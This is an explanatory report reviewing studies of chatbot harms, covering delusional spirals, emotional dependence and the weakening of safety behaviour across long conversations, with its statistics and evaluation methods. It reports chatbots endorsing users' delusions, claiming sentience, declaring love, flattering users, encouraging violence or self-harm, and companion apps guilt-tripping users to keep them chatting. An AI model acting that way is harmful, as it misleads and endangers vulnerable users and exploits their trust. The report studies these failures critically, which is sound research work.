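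To quantify the logs, the researchers read them, listed 53 recurring features and refined the list to 28 codes. Each code describes something a user's or chatbot's message may do, such as claim that the chatbot is sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message together with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted. The researchers counted a score of 7 as a match for most codes, but required a 9 for those concerning harm and a few others.

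The researchers checked Gemini's labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three human raters per message. The labels matched the majority of the raters 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.566, close to the raters' 0.613 agreement with one another on a similar measure. But most of Gemini's errors were false matches. It marked 116 matches that the raters rejected and missed 8 that they found. In the randomly selected half of the sample, Gemini marked 49 matches and the raters marked 25.

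The study's rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and some are much firmer than others:

| What the message does | Share of messages, according to Gemini | Gemini's matches that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
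| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is the best supported here. Roughly a fifth of the chatbots' messages suggested that the chatbot had feelings or a mind, and the people receiving them were losing the ability to judge whether that was true. The figure for grand significance is unreliable, and the human raters also disagreed with one another about that code.

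Moore and colleagues found that over 70% of what the chatbots wrote was sycophantic in some way, and that over 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots combined, contained signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes restating what the user said, which good listeners also do. Signs of delusion include mystical themes and any message that attributes emotions to the chatbot. The 45% figure is higher than the 15.5% of user messages with delusional thinking in the narrower sense, partly because it includes these extra signs and partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often than the users did. Mehta and colleagues put the chatbots' rate at 28.6%.

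All 19 users expressed friendship toward the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Moore and colleagues then examined whether such messages came before longer conversations. For each code they fitted the equation

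log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The number e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length after a message with the code to the remaining length after one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. The remaining conversation was more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

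Declarations of love may have kept people talking, but the equation has no term for differences between users. If the people who enjoyed romantic role-play also had longer chats about everything, the ratio would exceed 1 even if romance had no effect. People already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to declare affection. The finding is a good reason to run an experiment on chatbots' claims of love and sentience, but a weak basis for calculating how much time those claims add.

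**Suicidal and violent thoughts.** Because these messages matter so much, two of the researchers read every one that Gemini had identified. They confirmed 69 user messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 with thoughts of violence against others. The chatbots responded very differently to the two:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
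| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicide, referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage of the preprint gives 17% for encouragement of violence, but its chart and the published summary both give 33.3%. A larger doubt about the figure is that Gemini alone classified the chatbots' replies, whereas the researchers checked the users' messages by hand. In the validation sample, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 matches for encouraging violence, and the same for self-harm. The 33.3% corresponds to about 27 of the 82 messages, so if only three in ten of those cases were genuine, about eight would remain. Eight would still be a serious failure, and the chatbots' low rate of discouraging violence does not depend on how encouragement was classified. Developers have worked for years on responses to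 suicide but, judging by these logs, had given less attention to violence.

Even with better coding, the study could not show how common spirals are, because its participants were volunteers who had already concluded that a chatbot harmed them, and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion. It also has no comparison group of people who chatted as much and stayed well, so it cannot show whether 70% sycophancy is specific to spirals or typical of how these chatbots write to everyone. Where the model was known, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from conversations with GPT-5. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

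### Measuring the feedback loop

None of these rates shows whether the chatbot was influencing the user or the user was influencing the chatbot. People have long worked new technology into their delusions. Radio and television supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them, and a chatbot might likewise only echo beliefs that would have developed in the same way without it.

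Mehta and colleagues tested this explanation on logs from 19 users with 390,447 messages, almost the same number as in the earlier study. They treated every message that endorsed a delusion as a push on the messages that followed. A push can come from either side and act on either side, which gives four pathways. On each one the pushes add up and then fade:

log-odds that the next message is delusional = baseline + sum of (strength × remaining pushes) over the pathways that lead to its writer

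Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researchers estimated each pathway's strength from the logs, and also its half-life, the number of later messages by the affected side after which half of a push has gone. From these they calculated the average push over all conversations:

| Pathway | Strength of one push | Half-life, in messages | Average effect on the odds |
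|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but only about 5% of that effect is left after two replies. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages starts out much weaker, but 58% of it remains after two replies. The chatbot produces new delusional replies before the effects of the old ones have faded, so the effects accumulate. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning between pushes from the user.

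This fits the way a chatbot continues a text that includes its own earlier replies. The usual explanation is sycophancy, which is a response to the user, but in these logs the chatbot's consistency with itself had a larger effect. A model trained to resist a user's false claim when it first appears could still be unable to reverse itself after accepting one.

To test whether the chatbots affected the users, the researchers removed that effect from the equations and fitted them again. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, when about 8 would be significant at the usual 5% level). With so many messages, even a small effect would pass this test, so the estimated size of the effect is more informative. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about half.

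That is still a statement about prediction. If a night without sleep made a user's messages more delusional for hours and the chatbot followed along, the equations might overstate the chatbot's influence. The apparent flywheel may also be partly an effect of subject matter, because a chatbot helping with a long document about a false theory will keep producing delusional messages until the work ends. The language model that labeled each message also read the three before it, which could make neighboring labels too similar. An experiment could settle these questions, but it would mean trying to induce delusions in people, which Mehta and colleagues rightly rule out.

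### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a user who reasons well would be safe from delusional spiraling. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round, the user expresses an opinion and the chatbot reports on one of two relevant news items. An impartial chatbot picks an item at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed, making it up if necessary. The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds, but at first the user assumes every report is impartial.

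In the simulations, 60% of news items would point to danger if vaccines were dangerous, and 40% do so although they are safe. Take a user who starts at 50%, voices a worry, and hears about an alarming headline. Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous | headline) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The user has raised their estimate from 50% to 60%, which would be correct if the headline had been chosen at random, but the chatbot chose it because the user was worried.

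Each further alarming report multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. A second alarming report in a row raises the user's confidence to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. After twelve in a row, the user's confidence is above 99%, the level at which Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The user's belief feeds back into the conversation by affecting what they say next. In the model, a user who is 60% convinced that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion 60% of the time. If vaccines are in fact safe, the chance that the next report is alarming is π × (user's belief) + (1 − π) × 0.4. With π = 0.8, this is 48% for an undecided user, 56% for one at 60% and 80% for one at 90%. A single alarming report is thus enough to make further alarming reports more likely than reassuring ones, and their likelihood rises as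 the user's belief grows. The chatbot has no aim of deceiving anyone, and would have pushed the user toward the truth if they had begun by voicing confidence in vaccines.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common at π = 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users spiraled. A chatbot that made up reports at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every value of π, so the harm came both from the reports being false and from their agreement with the user's opinion. The researchers cite an estimate that real leading models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time.

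They then tried two remedies, one of which was to forbid the chatbot to make anything up. This made spirals less frequent but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which true headlines to mention. Better fact-checking would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The other remedy was to warn the user. If the user knows that the chatbot is sycophantic exactly half of the time, an alarming report after a voiced worry has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if they are safe. The same headline then moves the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to only 53%. In the simulations, users had to work out how often the chatbot was sycophantic (π), and the warning greatly reduced the number of spirals. Some users still spiraled when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was so constant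 that users noticed it and stopped trusting the reports. When the researchers combined the remedies, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth fooled warned users more often than one that invented things, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

Brooks's case resembles the model in some respects. He came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but neither his suspicion nor his requests for confirmation ended the spiral. Someone who counts fifty reassurances from the same chatbot as independent evidence will be practically certain long before the last one, even though the fiftieth adds almost nothing to the first.

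Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people can resist. This overstates the result, because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A much less rational person who can talk to a skeptical sister might do better. The simulated chatbot is also simplified. It responds only to the user's latest opinion and lacks the strongest pathway in the real logs, the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. The model shows that sycophancy alone can produce a spiral in a careful reasoner, but not how much of any real spiral sycophancy explains.

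### Simulated users and an attempt to intervene

Another simulation from March 2026 used actual language models on both sides of the conversation. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. As a comparison group, they selected 18,596 people with similar writing habits who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering and did not post in the mental health forums.

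The researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five posts by one of these people and told it to write as that person would. It then held a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier gave each message a "DelusionScore", the estimated probability that the text was delusion-related. Scores for simulated users from the first group rose over the conversations, while those for the comparison group stayed level or fell. The researchers put the average increase at 233% relative to the comparison group. Language that questioned reality and language that showed compulsive reasoning increased most.

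The researchers then let the current DelusionScore influence the chatbot's replies, and the scores rose substantially less. This approach is attractive because the chatbot responds to the direction of the whole conversation instead of judging each message separately, and an operator could apply it without retraining the model.

It is less clear what the score measures. The researchers trained the classifier to recognize posts from the selected forums, and when two people labeled 100 posts by hand, their labels matched the forum of origin 80% of the time. Some of those forums are for people with depersonalization, who feel that the world is unreal but generally know that this is only a feeling. The score may therefore rise when a user talks more about unreality, even if their beliefs are no more delusional. The users were also simulated, and a language model that imitates a troubled person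 for 34 turns may exaggerate the part regardless of what the chatbot says.

The test of the intervention has a similar weakness. The same score steered the chatbot and measured the result, so replies that only changed the subject would count as a success. A change of subject might have helped Brooks a little in the first week. By the third week, he believed the world was in danger, and everything the chatbot had already told him would have made a change of subject less likely to help.

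## Emotional dependence

Emotional reliance can be harder to see in a transcript than a delusional spiral, which contains false statements that a reader can point to. Every reply can be kind, accurate and sensible even as the reliance grows, because most of the harm happens elsewhere in the user's life.

### What counts as emotional reliance

OpenAI separates healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations.

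Frequent use alone doesn't meet this definition, since a programmer may consult a chatbot sixty times a day without feeling anything for it. Neither does enjoyment, since someone can look forward to an evening chat and still see their friends. Companionship comes closer, but it is too common to be a sign of trouble by itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed said they had turned to AI for company, socializing or emotional support within the previous year, and 12% did so weekly or daily. Therapeutic use has a goal outside the conversation, such as making a difficult phone call to a sister. It turns into reliance if the person rehearses the call for months and never makes it.

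The definition is harder to apply to an isolated man whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot, and who feels better for it. His attachment is exclusive only because he has nobody else. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, quotes a participant who was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The man is not emotionally reliant by OpenAI's wording, since the chatbot cannot damage friendships he doesn't have. That seems right as long as his realistic alternative is talking to no one. The judgment changes if a neighbor invites him to lunch and he declines because the chatbot is easier company. It may also change if he stops going to the places where he might have met the neighbor, but the harm would then be a friendship that never formed, which nobody can observe.

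Whether a user is reliant on a chatbot depends on what they would otherwise do with their evenings over weeks or months, and a tester can't learn that from a single reply. "I'm glad you told me. How did the interview go?" is a good message on the first evening and on the hundredth, whether or not the user has spoken to anyone in between. In OpenAI's example of how ChatGPT should respond to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A tester can check for replies like that and mark down any that discourage someone from seeing friends, but those grades don't measure how attached the user is.

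### The OpenAI and MIT studies of 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional dependence by analyzing real ChatGPT use and running a controlled trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. The classifiers were used to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence, affection from the user, or pet names from the chatbot. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

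Emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group of users. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for signs of emotional use. These signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Most users' habits changed little over the three months of the study, though small groups became either more or less emotional in their use. Even among power users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

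An average over all users would almost completely hide these people. The researchers couldn't explain how they ended up in the top tenth. They knew nothing about bereavements, divorces or other events in the users' lives, and couldn't tell whether the chatbot drew people in or gave lonely people what they were already looking for.

In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. That made nine groups of roughly 109 people each. According to Phang and colleagues, 2,539 people joined and 981 finished.

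Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). The dependence questionnaire covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. It did not measure harm from the attachment, so a high score alone does not establish emotional reliance as OpenAI defines it.

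After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. The researchers suggest that these users may have come to rely on the chatbot more for decisions than for comfort, but they did not test this.

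Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot may make voice look less harmful than it is. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking longer, comparing people with equal usage time leaves out that harm.

The result that drew most attention was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. But participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, and those who socialized less at the start tended to talk to ChatGPT more. The correlation between total use and the change in socializing was −0.217, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in that change. This correlation may also reflect people whose social lives were already shrinking.

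The trial also included very little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Allan Brooks, whose delusional spiral lasted three weeks, averaged about 14 hours a day. A trial that instructed people to talk to a chatbot all day would be unethical if the researchers suspected harm, so evidence about such heavy use will probably have to come from chat logs and case histories.

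On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, which was too late to catch any attachment that formed in the first few days.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later examined whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal matters. A month of daily conversations had shifted their preferences away from people and toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Those same personal topics had been associated with lower dependence scores. A person can evidently come to prefer a chatbot's company without feeling distress when it is unavailable, and a questionnaire about distress would miss that change.

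### Trials that filled some of the gaps

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, added the missing comparison with people who were not using AI. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ) more in the 14-day group than in the control group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and was still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the break ended.

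Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the most likely explanation has little to do with attachment. Some said they went back to asking relatives and colleagues for things like recipes and ideas. An assistant can apparently replace small amounts of human contact without users becoming fond of it. The benefit did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, which doesn't support the idea that the heaviest users suffer most.

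The effect was small, and the researchers found no improvement in mood or general wellbeing. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the control group leaving before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group. More important for the question of dependence, everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who felt unable to give up their chatbot would probably have refused.

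Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's personality makes users attached to it. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose inner workings are open to researchers, and added or subtracted a fixed pattern in its internal calculations as it wrote. This made it warmer, with jokes, displays of emotion and signs of interest in the relationship, or cooler and more formal. They randomly assigned five versions to the 2,028 British adults from the survey, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional topics and others politics. Nearly nine in ten finished.

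| What participants reported, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cool ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
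| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, because people with an addiction can want more of something even as they like it less. Participants with a warm chatbot showed a similar pattern on a small scale. They found it less engaging as the weeks passed, but were increasingly sad when conversations ended. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a daily routine.

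The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. That figure is easy to misread, because random ups and downs would put some people in every group. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

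Access to earlier conversations had almost no effect on any of this. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's memory helped cause their injuries, and this result is some evidence against that claim. But ten minutes of chat a day for a month leaves far less in memory than the thousands of messages in some of those cases.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied flattery rather than warmth. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. They had come to feel almost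 as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and the narrowing of that gap statistically explained part of their lower satisfaction.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had labeled the measure exploratory before they began. Still, it suggests one way sycophancy could contribute to emotional reliance. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes with a chatbot that never disagrees may find it less satisfying to spend time with a friend who sometimes does. OpenAI's definition would count that as reliance only once the friendship suffered.

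All of these trials lasted a month or less. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Heavier users also spent less time with others in person, and that difference statistically accounted for most of the association. The associations were weak. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing together, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and turned to the app afterward.

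The trials make it plausible that chatbot use has a small average effect on loneliness or social satisfaction. None of them found a participant who developed the all-consuming attachment that families describe in the lawsuits, but they were unlikely to, because the volunteers used the chatbots moderately and for a few weeks.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a bond. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

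The reprieve lasted about six months. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked a specific model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

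These reactions are good evidence that some people were strongly attached to one particular model. People rarely describe a software update as a death, and the protesters had access to a newer model that could do most of the same work. The dependence questionnaire in the MIT trial also measures distress at separation, and here people expressed it without a researcher asking.

But many protesters had other reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. One creative professional, for example, had built a business around the model and lost access without notice. Some posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and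 also found that users objected to the replacement's quality and to how OpenAI had made the decision, as well as to the loss of a relationship.

The posts cannot show how common attachment was. Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, and users who were indifferent to the change, or relieved by it, had no reason to use the hashtag. People also write public posts for an audience, and grief attracts more attention than a complaint about formatting. The protest therefore neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

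Grief also doesn't show that the attachment was harmful, since people grieve for good friends and pets. A user who cried over GPT-4o might have neglected her family for it, or might have used it to get through a hard year with her family's support. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how she lived before OpenAI withdrew the model and what she did afterward with the time she had spent on it.

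### Evidence of benefit

People who say a chatbot makes them feel better are probably right, at least for the moment. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people were significantly less lonely after each daily chatbot session than before it. They were also less lonely than a control group on all seven days, though the difference was significant on only four. Participants had expected less benefit than they got. Loneliness also fell gradually in both groups over the week, so the experiment is stronger evidence of short-term relief than of lasting improvement.

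The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues fits that reading. Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. By the end, neither warmth nor coolness had made a discernible difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or to a measure of loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics scored slightly worse on the first measure than those who had discussed politics. But the researchers caution that they tested a general-purpose chatbot, not one trained for therapy. A program that clinicians designed to treat depression could still work.

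Temporary relief from loneliness is still worth having unless it displaces something better. Kirk and colleagues did not find that warm chatbots damaged their users' social health.

Another reason to take the benefit seriously is that users say a chatbot doesn't judge them. In interviews cited by Wu, 18 users of the companion app Replika described it as accepting and understanding and felt that it had improved their wellbeing. When Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. They expected much less judgment from it. Those who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and more satisfying than people who got a human did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI did not find it more empathetic. The human in these studies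 was a stranger, so the results apply more to talking to someone new than to giving up a close friend.

There is also some evidence that companion chatbots are not addictive by nature. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

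This evidence favors letting the isolated man with no realistic alternative keep his chatbot. It is much less reassuring about someone who has friends and is gradually seeing less of them, because a short-term drop in loneliness could make the next invitation easier to refuse.

### Ratings, return visits and the user's interest

Thumbs-up ratings and return visits don't measure whether a user's life is going better. In most uses of a chatbot, they accompany real benefit. For example, someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet likes the answer, comes back with the next problem and is better off. But people who rely on a chatbot emotionally can like its responses and keep returning without being better off. A company that tracks only ratings and return visits will count a lonely person's growing attachment as a success.

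Part of the conflict arises because developers usually collect preferences from single interactions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots lost most of their early lead in engagement, partly because people had come to like the cool versions more. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would therefore make the model warmer than users would want after a month.

Asking people later would not solve the whole problem, because they may knowingly prefer a chatbot that does them little good. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

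Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, and that these tactics increased engagement. The businesses behind these apps chose this behavior deliberately, but training on approval could produce a milder version without anyone choosing it.

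The opposing worry is paternalism. Adults are entitled to choose whose company they keep, and a developer that judges a lonely person to be too attached may take away the best comfort they have. One protester wrote in August 2025, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI has since moved partway toward that position. It says feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of later models, and it now lets people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

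Such settings respect users' choices, but they also let the people most at risk choose the version they will become most attached to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, since the warmest put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth. Developers could better judge what is good for users by asking them after a month or two about their sleep, work and friends, and by including those who had stopped using the chatbot. Those answers take months to collect, whereas developers can see clicks and return visits the same day.

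## Weakening of safeguards as a conversation grows

In safeguard weakening, the model follows its safety rules less reliably as the conversation grows, whereas delusional spirals and emotional reliance both involve a change in the user. OpenAI said the model's safety training may degrade, but the parameters that store this training stay the same throughout the conversation, so the cause has to lie in the growing context.

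In the plainest form of the failure, the same request gets a worse answer late in a conversation than it would have got early. A user who announces that they have stopped taking a prescribed drug might get the advice to ring their doctor in the first exchange, and congratulations in the four-hundredth. A tester can check for this by keeping the message fixed and varying what comes before it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) writes the comparison as

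p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is the question, y the reply, ∅ an empty context and c the context that has built up.

A model can also fail to connect a warning sign with a later request that looks innocent, such as when a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep asks about driving times. The warning sign changes what the right response is, so if the model answers as it would have at the start of the conversation, comparing its early and late replies to the same message would not reveal the failure.

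Safeguards may also weaken because the model drifts into a different character. It begins as a helpful assistant and ends up writing as the user's lover, or as a mind the user has awakened. Post-training taught the assistant character its safety rules, and another character may not share them.

Some people try to wear down a model's safeguards, which is different from safeguards failing for users who never tried to defeat them.

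### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on conversations that had already gone wrong. The researchers picked 589 excerpts, totaling 12,591 messages, from the logs of their earlier study. The excerpts came from 18 users who had reported delusions and psychological harm. Each has at most 20 messages, which let the researchers check by hand that no identifying details remained.

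DelusionEval tests models by replaying recorded conversations. For a stretch with ten user messages and ten replies, the tested model receives the first user message and writes a reply, which the researchers score and then discard. Next it receives that message, the original chatbot's reply, and the second user message, and writes another reply. This continues up to the tenth user message. Every model faces exactly the same conversation, but its replies can't change what the user says next. A model whose first reply would have calmed the user down still has to answer a tenth message from someone the original chatbot had agitated.

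The researchers looked for 16 behaviors in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content (such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient), relationship behavior (such as declaring love), facilitating harm, and discouraging harm. For each behavior, they chose up to 50 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown it often.

A model judge, GPT-5.1, scores from 0 to 10 how well each new reply matches the behavior. Scores at or above a cutoff (5, 7 or 9, depending on the behavior) count as 1 and the rest as 0. A model's overall score for behavior *a* is

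S_a = (Σ_h Σ_u s_{a,h,u}) / (Σ_h U_h)

where s is the 0 or 1 for the reply to user message *u* in history *h*, and U_h is the number of user messages in that history. If a model endorses a delusion in four of ten replies in one history and two of five in another, it scores 6/15, or 40%. Every reply counts equally, so the people who contributed most stretches weigh most. One contributed 99 and another only 3.

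The paper's accuracy figure for its judge, 77.9%, comes from the earlier study, in which Gemini did the labeling. On messages that people had also labeled, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate (79.8%) but had a lower kappa (0.509 against 0.562). A judge that gets about one reply in five wrong can separate good models from bad ones, but a gap of a few points between two models' scores means little.

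### The effect of 350 earlier messages

In the main test, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same real conversation before each tested excerpt.

If those earlier messages were as long as the ones in the test stretches, 350 of them would total roughly 50,000 words. A user like Allan Brooks would have passed that point within the first few days.

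Part of the rise may come from a change in which conversations the test covers. A stretch can be tested with 350 extra messages only if that many came before it, so the 41.1% covers only long conversations, while the 30.0% covers all of them. People far into a long conversation may write messages that are harder to answer well. A fairer comparison would use the same stretches at every length, which the researchers did for delusional content and for discouraging violence but not for self-harm. The self-harm stretches also come from only six people. Because the score covers every reply in a stretch, some of the failures may be replies to messages that weren't about self-harm.

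To estimate the effect of length on each group of behaviors, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

y = α + β_d × (N / 100) + β_p × (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's preceding replies that already showed the behavior. A longer history might contain a higher proportion of bad replies for the chatbot to copy, and β_p controls for that effect. β_d is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same.

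| Group of behaviors | Effect of 100 extra messages on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Relationship | about +6 percentage points |
| Delusional content | about +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | no clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | no clear effect |

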